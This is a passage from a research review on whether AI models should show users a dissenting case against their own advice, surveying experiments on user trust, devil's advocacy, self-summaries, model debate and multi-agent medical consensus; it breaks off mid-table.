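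According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's November 2025 instructions for Claude were to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" when someone asks for an opposing view. Passing means describing the view so well that people who hold it would accept the description. Fortune does not mention any requirement to present an opposing view unasked.

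Claude Sonnet 5's habit of giving no verdict on policy fits those instructions, but it must come at least partly from training, because Pradhan and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with one line telling every model to be a helpful assistant. Claude was much less reticent outside politics, and argued for its own side on rent, pair programming and whether to "reply all" to an email. The accountant's dilemma is moral and personal, so rules about political opinions may not protect her from being steered.

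Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in the same month. It gives a model two opposing requests on the same topic, such as to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare and to argue that the law weakens it. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes three measures: whether the model puts equal effort into both replies, whether it acknowledges counterarguments, and how often it refuses.

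The published even-handedness scores were mostly high. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Fortune reports 94%, not 95%, for Sonnet 4.5.

A high score for even-handedness doesn't mean a model shows people the case against its own answer. The score is based on requests for an argument, which resemble the advocacy framing in which all six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested did almost perfectly. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, yet its successor, Grok 4.6, pushed its own side on policy harder than any other model in their study. Both results can hold because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still recommend only one side when someone asks what to do.

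The measure of counterarguments comes closer to testing for dissent. But the signs of acknowledgement eWeek mentions include words like "however" and "although", which appear in hedged answers too. "You should report the fraud, although it may cost you your job" would presumably earn some credit, even though it barely argues for staying silent.

OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025. According to Pradhan and colleagues, models in the test answer slanted versions of the same question. Neither company's test first measures which side the model would choose, so neither can distinguish a model that sets its view aside from one that has no view. The researchers also looked for a comparable test of moral advice and found none.

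A test for surfaced dissent could combine parts of these methods. Testers would ask a model for a recommendation on a contested question, without mentioning any leaning, and check whether the reply includes a case for a different conclusion. People who hold the opposing view could then judge whether they would accept that case as their own, which would apply the Ideological Turing Test to unrequested arguments. The test would also need questions with clear answers, such as whether tall people may play sports, because a model that presented a dissent on those would pass the rest of the test while giving bad advice.

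## How does seeing a dissent change users' decisions and trust?

Even a well-written dissent may not help users. In the experiments so far, people follow an AI model's advice less often when they also see a contrary opinion. This protects them from some bad advice, but they also reject more good advice, and their decisions often end up no more accurate.

A dissent's effect on trust is hard to judge without asking whether the trust is warranted. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a model. It is warranted if the model's advice is usually right or, on a contested value question, if its facts are correct and it hasn't missed anything that would change the verdict. A dissent that lowers trust is useful if the trust was unwarranted and harmful if it was warranted. A questionnaire can measure how much people trust a model, but to find out whether that trust is warranted, researchers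 have to compare how people respond to good and bad advice.

### When a second model disagrees

In an early direct test, which Reingold and colleagues first presented in 2023 and published in full in 2024, 178 participants judged whether the same 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw a warning that the AI could make mistakes, along with the same predictions from a main model, which was wrong about eight of the reviews.

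The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of about 45. One group saw only the predictions. A second group also saw the predictions, with the words that supported the prediction highlighted in each review. A third saw those words and then a second model's opposite prediction, with the words that supported it. The last group saw the words that the main model counted for and against its own prediction.

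People who saw only the supporting words followed 60.6% of the wrong predictions, while those who also saw the second model's dissent followed 49.1%. Showing the main model's own evidence for and against its prediction barely helped. People who saw it followed 59.5% of the wrong predictions, significantly more than the dissent group (p = 0.009, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time). Dissent from a second model therefore led people to follow fewer wrong predictions than mixed evidence from one model did, but this dissent consisted of highlighted words, and the result may not hold for written arguments.

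Accuracy was 59.3% with the supporting words alone and 57.6% with a dissent, a difference small enough to be chance. Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissents reduce overreliance without reducing accuracy. But if people reject more wrong predictions and their accuracy doesn't rise, they must also be rejecting more right ones. Let W be the share of the eight wrong predictions that people follow, and R the share of the twelve right ones. Their accuracy is then

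(12R + 8(1 − W)) ÷ 20.

For accuracy to stay the same, R must fall by two-thirds as much as W. W fell by 11.5 points, so R would have to fall by about 7.7 points. Accuracy dipped slightly, so R fell by more than that. The middle row of the table follows from the published averages and the formula.

| | Supporting words only | With a dissent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed (W) | 60.6% | 49.1% | −11.5 |
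| Right predictions followed (R) | 72.6% | 62.1% | −10.5 |
| Accuracy | 59.3% | 57.6% | −1.7 |

Underreliance rose from about 27% to 38% when people saw the dissent. They trusted the model less, but the dissent barely improved their ability to tell when to trust it. They followed correct predictions 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the dissent, and 13 points more often with it.

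The experiment's design helps explain this. The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so every prediction came with a dissent, and participants couldn't use the presence of one to tell which predictions were wrong. They could learn only from the highlighted words, and they seem to have learned little from those. A few said they followed whichever prediction had more highlighting.

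Many others seem to have ignored both models. The researchers later gave the same reviews to 45 people without any AI help, who were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the main model, whose predictions they never saw, was 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw the model's predictions and supporting words, but close to the unaided level among those who also saw a dissent. One person who saw a dissent described the habit of looking at the AI's suggestion and then going "with my own determination".

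Whether this is an improvement depends on the model's accuracy. On these 20 reviews it was right 60% of the time, no better than people working alone, so they lost little by disregarding it. On the full collection of reviews it was right about 87% of the time, while people are right at most 62% of the time. If dissents accompanied verdicts that were right 90% of the time, and agreement fell by the same amounts as in the table, people's accuracy would drop by about eight percentage points.

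Participants also rated their trust in the AI suggestions on a five-point scale, and the dissent group gave the lowest ratings. Their lower trust was reasonable for these reviews, but people might well react the same way to a more trustworthy model.

### Second opinions on every question, or on request

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found the same trade-off in larger experiments. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with a recommendation from an AI model. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another person's judgement of every review. This group followed the AI's mistakes less often and rejected its correct recommendations more often, especially when the other person frequently disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. They took longer but were more confident in their correct decisions.

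In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model instead of a person. This made no difference, so the content of the opinion seems to have mattered more than its supposed source. That is consistent with the hotel review experiment, in which only the more effective dissent came with a contrary prediction. The result leaves open whether a model could get the same effect by arguing for a contrary conclusion itself.

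Lu and colleagues noticed that second opinions often disagreed with the AI when it was right, which cancelled much of the benefit. They therefore ran a third experiment, with 336 people, in which some participants could choose when to see a second opinion. Results for everyone given this option were much like before. Among people who asked at least once, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

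This evidence for showing dissents on request is encouraging but weak. People who ask for a second opinion may be more careful than those who don't, and the researchers could only compare them with similar people who couldn't ask for one. The users who most need a dissent may also never think to ask for it.

### One dissenter or an even split

A user with several AI advisers can see how many dissent as well as what they argue. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people, who each made 50 predictions from short profiles. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of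 the time and explained its prediction in a few sentences.

Participants made better decisions with three AIs than with one on income (74% correct against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Five AIs did not significantly improve decisions over one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba also compared how participants responded when all three AIs agreed and when one dissented. For predictions where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's, the table shows the share in which the participant then switched.

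| Task | The three AIs | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | One dissenter | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | One dissenter | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 37% | 35% |

People who had the right answer about someone's income gave it up almost four times out of five when all three AIs contradicted them. A single dissenting AI halved that rate, but it also halved the rate at which people accepted a correction. In these cases of initial disagreement, final answers were right six to nine percentage points less often after split advice than after unanimous advice, depending on the task.

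Tsuchiya and Baba partly attribute the effect of unanimity to conformity, the tendency to go along with a group. Some participants described it that way, and one felt "I had to go along" when the AIs formed a majority. But following a unanimous panel more readily than a divided one is also sensible, since several advisers who agree are more likely to be right. And the researchers didn't randomly assign which profiles divided the AIs, so those profiles were probably harder for people too.

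When one of five AIs disagreed with the rest, people's final answers were still more accurate than the ones they gave before seeing the advice. After a three-to-two split, their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and on income and reoffending they were less confident in them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. If the AIs had made their mistakes independently, a three-to-two majority would still have been right 70% of the time, as often as a single AI. But the AIs learned from the same data and may have shared the same weaknesses on these profiles, so the majority may have been less reliable than that. The evidence for confusion is also mixed. Some people complained of it in their comments, but in the final questionnaire, those who saw five AIs did not report significantly more confusion than those who saw one.

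In a follow-up with 88 new participants, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance. Companies may therefore gain little by presenting a dissent as the opinion of a second character.

A model can also make people more cautious by expressing uncertainty. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced excessive agreement with AI. Like dissents, these phrases help people decide which answers to check only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. They are quicker to read than a dissent because they add only a few words.

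### Can people learn when to trust a model?

People who use a model every day might learn from experience how much weight its verdicts and dissents deserve. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that users do learn this, but only if someone tells them the right answer afterwards.

The researchers asked students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the experiment that tested feedback most directly, the model argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in the first four with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of. Half the students learned the correct answer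 after each conversation. The table shows how many of the roughly 200 students who talked with the model gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students became much more wary of the model that had misled them. Without it, they gave in to the unreliable model at least as often as to the reliable one (48% versus 38%, a difference that could be chance). Feedback also had a drawback. Students who had seen the model be right four times had good reason to trust it in general, but they were also the most likely to follow it into a mistake. A dissent could help in that situation, but Jones and colleagues did not test one.

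People can also seem more discerning in a survey of trust than they are in their decisions. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students recognised to some extent that the unreliable model made more errors. On a seven-point scale, they rated how often it was wrong at 4.0, against 3.0 for the reliable model. Yet in the last conversation 89% of them adopted the unreliable model's answer, compared with 90% for the reliable one. They had felt unsure about these questions, which makes people easier to persuade.

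Trust in the models seems to start high. In the final experiment, the researchers compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions, and gave everyone feedback. The model persuaded people in 83% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 65%. It had this advantage from the first conversation, before either had a track record. Across the experiments, people mostly lost trust in unreliable advisers rather than gradually building it in reliable ones.

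Jones and colleagues point out that interpersonal and political matters may never produce clear feedback. The accountant may eventually learn whether she read her company's accounts correctly, but keeping or losing her job after reporting the fraud wouldn't prove whether the advice to report it was right. She could follow a model's moral advice for years without learning how much to trust it.

A dissent can't replace that feedback, because nobody confirms the dissent either. It can point her to something she can check, such as the accounts she hasn't seen. But the students' conversations are a reason to be cautious about any fluent argument. If a model's arguments can persuade people to give up correct answers they were almost certain of, a mistaken dissent could do the same.

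### Moral and political questions

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Few experiments have tested two-sided AI advice on moral or political questions. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 on AI advice about such questions show people one side at a time, so they test the verdict and the dissent separately.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, come closest to testing the effect of seeing a dissent. They gave 130 people two moral dilemmas. In one, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants said whether the sacrifice was appropriate, then read a counterargument to their answer, written by ChatGPT. About 32% changed their answer on the first dilemma and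 37% on the second.

Some participants might have changed sides anyway, because the experiment had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument. People were more likely to change if they had felt unsure or found the question hard, but their general trust in AI made no significant difference. A dissent may therefore influence someone who doesn't trust the model that wrote it. On the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were also more likely to go along with the counterargument. Tamura and colleagues suggest that people with fewer mental resources may rely on the AI for some of their reasoning. If so, a dissent meant to encourage reflection could lead some readers to reflect less.

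Because these dilemmas have no agreed answer, a change of mind alone shows neither overreliance nor improvement. A count of reversals can't distinguish people who noticed a consideration they cared about and had overlooked, which would be a good sign, from people who gave way to the most recent argument, which would be a bad one.

An AI's recommendation alone could shift a user's view before she reaches the dissent. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five swayed people even when it came without an argument.

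 The recommendation alone could therefore shift a user's view before she reaches the dissent.

Contrary arguments about politics can change people's opinions, but not everyone's and not always in the same direction. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with someone else. Of the three types of chatbot, the one that took the opposing view shifted their opinions the most. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes 336 people who talked to chatbots instructed to persuade them from a political standpoint. Moderates who were open to other arguments seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. That last finding comes from reading the conversations, so it is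 a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations between people and AI models with deliberative polls, events where a sample of citizens discuss an issue in depth. On average, the conversations moved people's attitudes in similar directions to the polls. But the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers found no evidence that the conversations did, possibly because people in the polls hear from others on the opposing side.

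None of these studies shows the same person both a recommendation and the case against it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) could be adapted to do so. Its participants compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants then chose which advisers they would consult, allow to draft a message, or allow to act for them. Researchers could use the same choices to compare an adviser that gives only a recommendation with one that adds a dissent, and learn whether people who like a dissent in a conversation still want one from a model that acts for them.

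### Do people on the losing side accept the decision?

The closest test of whether dissent makes an AI-supported decision seem legitimate involves votes rather than advice. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who lose a vote are more willing to accept the result as fair when they can see and hear why others voted as they did. Political scientists call this willingness "losers' consent."

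The 181 participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. Half then explored a display that placed other participants along a scale from opposition to support. They had to open three profiles, one from each part of the scale, and could read about those people's experiences and listen to recordings of them. The other half went straight from voting to the result. Everyone learned that the decision had gone against them.

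People who saw the display trusted the process more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood the decision better, by 0.77. They were also more willing to comply, by 0.34, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Their support for the policies did not change significantly, so they seem to have accepted the process more without coming to agree with the result. Similarly, people in Bentsen's Norwegian experiment were no less willing to accept a ruling when it was divided.

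These gains apply to people who had only voted. Among participants who had also spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, the display increased trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and took the defeat harder. Someone who has described a personal problem to a model at length may be more like them than like someone who only voted.

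The comparison group also learned almost nothing about how the decision was made, so any explanation might have raised trust, with or without opposing views. And the participants heard real people, which a dissent written by a model on behalf of the accountant's colleagues can't provide. One interviewee said that hearing voices made the others "seem like actual real people behind opinions".

The experiment also shows how trust can grow without being warranted. The researchers staged each result so that everyone lost, and selected profiles whose average support matched it. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but the display increased trust in votes whose outcomes were fixed in advance. One interviewee suspected that the percentages "were not real" but was reassured by hearing their own genuine recording among the profiles, even though the result was staged.

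### How a weak dissent can earn too much trust

Persuasion research suggests more specifically that a dissent may produce unwarranted trust when the AI rebuts it. Meta-analyses by Allen (1991) and O'Keefe (1999) pooled the results of many experiments comparing one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which mention opposing arguments. Both found that two-sided messages tend to be more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones if they rebut the opposing arguments, but have no such advantage if they leave them unanswered.

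Some people Fulay and colleagues interviewed reacted in line with this. One dismissed participants who stated their opinion without addressing the other side. Readers may infer from a rebuttal that the speaker is honest enough to mention objections, or that the objections have been examined and found to fail. Both inferences are fair if the speaker chose the strongest objection, but a message that rebuts a weak one gains the same credibility without deserving it.

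Suppose a model gives the accountant this answer: "Report the fraud. Some people would call this disloyal, but loyalty to a company doesn't require you to hide theft." She may think the model has considered both sides, but the answer omits the objection most likely to change her decision, which is that she may have seen only part of the accounts. If the accounts she hasn't seen would clear her managers, the rebuttal has made her more confident in a mistake. She can't easily notice the omission unless she already knows the objection.

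A strong dissent that the model leaves unanswered may lower users' trust even when the verdict is sound, as happened with the hotel reviews, while a weak objection that the model rebuts may raise trust even when the verdict is flawed. A company that chose between the two by asking users how much they trusted the answer, or by counting how often they followed the advice, would probably choose the weak objection.

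A better experiment would measure how differently people treat sound and flawed advice. Researchers could write pairs of verdicts on moral questions, identical except that one in each pair rests on a false claim or leaves out an important consideration. They could present each verdict alone, with a weak objection and a rebuttal, with the strongest objection and a rebuttal, or with a dissent and no rebuttal. Participants would say how much they trusted the advice, what they would do, and what they would check first. A good dissent would lower their trust in the flawed verdicts without lowering it much in the sound ones. If trust in both rose or fell together, the dissent would have changed participants' impression of the model without helping them judge its advice.

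## Is a dissent the model writes against itself a real one?

A dissent may work better when readers think its author means it. When psychologists compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people asked to argue against it, the sincere dissenters did more to make others think. A model that writes a dissent from its own verdict looks more like someone arguing on request.

### When a critic is only playing a part

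In 1587 the Catholic Church began using a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It dropped the role in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She suspects a real opponent made the Church examine the evidence more closely. She bases her view of sincere critics partly on two experiments.

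In the first, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The options ran up to more than $525,000, but everyone favoured less than $150,000, as the researchers had expected from earlier tests of the case. The messages each participant read from the other three were scripted. Two of the three always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants were told that they reflected the dissenter's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked for them.

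Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their original position. The devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

One explanation is that listeners doubt whether a devil's advocate believes her own argument. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. A scripted dissenter either spoke for herself or accepted the role of devil's advocate. In the devil's advocate groups, participants knew that she agreed with her assigned position, knew that she disagreed, or did not know her view. Everyone then proposed as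 many solutions as they could. People who had heard the dissenter speak for herself proposed more solutions and more creative ones than people who had heard any devil's advocate, including the one known to agree with her assigned position.

Nemeth thinks sincere dissent works because the dissenter shows conviction, takes a risk by speaking up and persists, so listeners have to consider that they may be wrong. Listeners also have no reason to try to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. The 2001 experiment suggests that conviction alone is not enough, since the request to dissent seems to have undermined the effect, perhaps because a person who speaks up on request risks nothing.

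Other research supports using assigned critics. A 1990 meta-analysis by the management scholar Charles Schwenk favoured devil's advocacy. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk likewise report that groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice, as did groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. Dialectical inquiry is closer to a full dissent, which has to reach a different conclusion.

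These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nemeth mainly compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters and measured how widely people thought, whereas Schwenk compared assigned critics with unchallenged advice. An assigned critic could be worse than a sincere one and still better than none. Schwenk's comparison is also closer to an AI developer's choice, because most users would otherwise see only a verdict. Still, Nemeth's assigned critics did not increase the number of solutions, so their benefit may depend on the task.

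### What to test instead of sincerity

The signs that a person is sincere mean little in a model. A developer can instruct a model to defend a position through any number of replies, so persistence doesn't prove that it is sincere. A model also doesn't risk friendships or a promotion by dissenting. Researchers who try to measure a model's beliefs usually check whether it gives the same answer repeatedly, which is evidence about its behaviour but doesn't settle whether it believes anything.

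Three properties can stand in for sincerity, and researchers can test all of them without deciding whether models have beliefs:

- **Fidelity:** the dissent reports a conclusion that the model itself reaches on some runs.
- **Strength:** the dissent makes the best available case for that conclusion.
- **Range:** the dissent can include views that the model rarely produces.

The accountant has found that her managers bill clients for work nobody did. If a model advises her to report them, a faithful dissent would mention that the same model sometimes recommends silence. A strong objection would be that she has seen only part of the accounts, not just that some people would call her disloyal. A dissent with range might include a reason that models tend to overlook, such as how losing her salary would affect her children.

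### Does the dissent match the model's other answers?

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) found in *SelfReflect* that asking a model what else it might have answered doesn't produce a faithful dissent. They asked 20 models factual questions, repeating each question 50 times, and compared the answers with each model's own summary of its possible answers.

Their standard for a perfect summary is that it tells a reader as much about the model's next answer as the sampled answers do:

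I(A; B) = I(S; B).

Here A is the set of sampled answers, S is the summary, B is a further answer from the same model, and I is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. To measure how far a summary falls short, the researchers hid one word of a further answer and had a second model predict it, first from the summary and then from the 50 answers. In their example, the hidden word is "Barton", the surname of Australia's first prime minister, and the second model gives it a probability of 70% from the summary and 78% from the answers. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities over many hidden words, so lower is better. The score agreed with human judgements of which summary was better almost as well as people agreed with one another.

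The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, in thousandths.

| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Gave one ordinary answer | 91 |
| Summarised all the answers it considered possible | 94 |
| Reasoned about the possibilities, then summarised them | 96 |
| Summarised ten of its own sampled answers | 85 |
| Summarised twenty of its own sampled answers | 84 |

The model's description of its own uncertainty was less faithful than a single answer with no alternatives. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did no better. Kirchhof and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 10,000 good summaries, but it improved only on the questions it had trained on. Models could summarise their range of answers well only when they were given a sample of those answers.

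Qwen's summaries erred mostly by listing too many possibilities. On 36% of questions, the summary listed several although the sampled answers all agreed, while on 7% it listed one although they differed. In the full breakdown, the model listed alternatives for about 67% of the questions it answered consistently and 85% of the rest. A list of alternatives was therefore only a weak sign that the model would have answered differently on another run. If dissents on value questions behave the same way, the accountant could read a fluent argument for staying silent from a model that would have told her on every run to report the fraud.

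An unfaithful list can still be useful. In one dataset, the model's ordinary answers included the correct answer to 71.3% of the questions, compared with 74.1% for its reasoned summaries and 76.0% for its summaries of sampled answers. Some of the alternatives that the model would rarely have given were evidently right. The accountant can use fidelity to judge how much the model's own advice varies, but a dissent that fails that test can still contain a good point.

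Kirchhof and colleagues did not test moral questions, and their models were smaller than today's leading ones, which may be better at summarising their own answers. For now, the safer design is to sample several answers and give the count, for example that seven out of ten recommended reporting.

### Is it the best opposing case?

Pradhan and colleagues found that models write full-strength arguments for either side on request, but a model can follow instructions completely and still miss the best point. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue worse against the position they normally take.

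The researchers asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Each model answered each question five times, and they treated its most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model stayed consistent. Resampling would yield few dissents on these questions, so a model may dissent only when instructed to. The models debated one another in pairs, three turns each, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

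All four models were more persuasive when they defended their prior belief, which suggests that a model may argue less persuasively when it dissents from its own verdict. But when the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave about 85% of its decisions on a given question to the same side, whichever models were debating. If the judge usually shared the debaters' views, they would have seemed more persuasive on their own side even if they had argued both sides equally well.

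A separate comparison of single arguments points the other way. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's prior belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. Carro and colleagues note that people who lie often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt that this explains the models' arguments. Another possibility is that an unexpected position needs more explaining. Either way, a reader can't judge how strong a dissent is by how polished it is.

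When one model argued second and could reply to the other, the judge favoured it in almost every pairing. A dissent that follows a verdict has the same advantage, so a fair test of its strength would present the two in both orders.

A different model might write a stronger dissent. Reingold and colleagues found that a second model's contrary prediction reduced overreliance more than one model's pros and cons did, but that doesn't show the second model had better arguments. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) compared models' arguments directly by testing them on other models. They had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to 2,052 multiple-choice questions. In a fresh conversation, a model answered one of the questions. If it was right, it read one of the arguments for a wrong answer and answered again.

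On average, models abandoned a correct answer about as often after reading a ten-sentence argument they had written themselves (50.2% of the time) as after reading one written by another model (48.6%). GPT-5.1 abandoned its answer more often after reading its own arguments than after reading those of other models (21.3% against 15.5%), while Llama 3.3 70B did so less often (79.3% against 83.3%).

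Choosing among arguments from several models made more difference than changing which model wrote them. For each question, the researchers picked the argument that had changed the most models' answers, and the average rate of changed answers rose to 61.5%. Some of that gain is built in, because the researchers selected and tested the arguments on the same models. More capable models also wrote more of the selected arguments. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of them, and the small Llama 3.1 8B wrote 3.7%. A developer who wants strong dissents would probably gain more from drafting several and picking the best than from switching to another model.

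How well an argument persuades other models is a dangerous standard for that choice, though. Every argument in the experiment defended a wrong answer, so the most effective ones were the most misleading. The best case for the accountant's silence should also pass a check of its facts and logic. That check matters most on moral subjects, where the models seem easiest to sway. They abandoned correct answers about 81% of the time on questions about moral disputes, compared with 21% in elementary mathematics. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have made them harder to mislead.

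The same results are a reason for caution about having a model write a case against its draft verdict and reconsider before it answers, because it might talk itself out of a sound verdict. When Nikeghbal and colleagues told a model that an argument was its own earlier work, it gave up correct answers even more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

### Does it reach views the model rarely produces?

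Even a faithful and well-argued dissent may come from a narrow set of ideas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One user could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children to support. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgements, with reasons. The researchers rewrote the posts, partly to keep models from recalling the replies, and asked each model for as many judgements as people had given.

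They measured the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. The gap was small when people nearly all agreed, but grew to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models when people were almost evenly split. If half the people approve, a gap of that size means the model's answers split roughly 84 to 16. Even the best models often gave mostly one judgement where people were divided.

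The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and compassion. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same, so the models did pick up the most common human concerns, but they used them much more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models underused inclusivity, communication and child welfare, among other values.

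Resampling can't do much about this, because a view that a model rarely produces will seldom appear in a small sample. If a view appears in a share p of the model's answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A view that appears in 2% of answers has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten answers and a 64% chance in fifty. Fidelity therefore limits range, because a dissent that sticks to what the model sometimes concludes can't offer the accountant a reason the model never gives, however many answers are sampled.

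Using several models helps only a little. Russo and colleagues built a council that drew its judgements from different models, and its average gap was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the best single models. On the most divisive dilemmas, the council's gap was still about 0.3. If each company's model had its own blind spots, combining them should have narrowed the gap more. More likely, the models share many blind spots, perhaps because they were trained on similar text in similar ways. Scherrer and colleagues' finding that leading models agreed strongly on ambiguous dilemmas fits this explanation.

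Telling the models which values to consider did more. The researchers worked out how often people mention each value on each topic, drew a set of values at random in those proportions, and asked the models to judge the dilemma with them in mind. This brought the models' judgements 64.3% closer to people's and made the models' values 13.1% more diverse. The values came from the same forum that supplied the human judgements, so the method might work less well for people unlike that forum's users. But it shows that a model can argue from concerns it would seldom raise on its own if someone tells it to consider them.

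### How a correct minority view can disappear

A good dissent can also be lost after a model produces it. In some medical AI systems, several copies of a model play specialists such as a radiologist or surgeon, discuss a case and pass their opinions to a step that writes one final answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 cases from six such systems, using an AI auditor that they had checked against medical experts.

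In 5.11% of cases, one or more agents in the minority had the right answer and the system kept the majority's wrong one. In one case, the radiology agent saw that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal and the summary repeated their reading. The rate was 3.75% when a system first combined the opinions, but between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Those later rounds probably contain harder cases, so the increase doesn't prove that further discussion makes a system more likely to reject a correct dissent.

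The overall rate is a share of all cases, including those in which no minority was right, so the share of correct minority views that were lost must be higher. However, the auditor tended to report problems that human experts did not, which would inflate the figures.

Giving the supposed expert more weight did not solve the problem. In 28.76% of cases, the final step relied on an agent's role without checking the evidence. In one, it followed the radiology agent over two specialists who had read a pelvic scan differently. Discussion rarely helped either, since agents repeated their initial views in 98.42% of cases. The summary sometimes obscured disagreements when the agents' answers were unanimous. In one case, three agents chose the same option for incompatible reasons, and the summary described their conflicting cancer-staging rules as differences in terminology.

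Zhu and colleagues recommend that doctors see the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions. The same applies to dissents produced by resampling, which also depend on a summary. If the accountant's model gives ten answers and one mentions that an auditor is due next week, a summary of the general trend could leave out the most useful fact in the set. The system should keep the minority answers in full until it has written the dissent, and let the accountant read them.

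### Comparing the ways to write a dissent

A developer can get a dissent by sampling the model repeatedly, by asking another model, or by instructing the model to argue the other side. The table compares the three.

| | Resampling | Another model | Instructed opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High, if the summary works from the sampled answers | Faithful to the other model's verdict, not the first model's | None unless sampling finds the same view |
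| Strength | Depends on how well the minority answers argue | About the same on average; better with a choice of several authors | Often polished, but may miss the best point |
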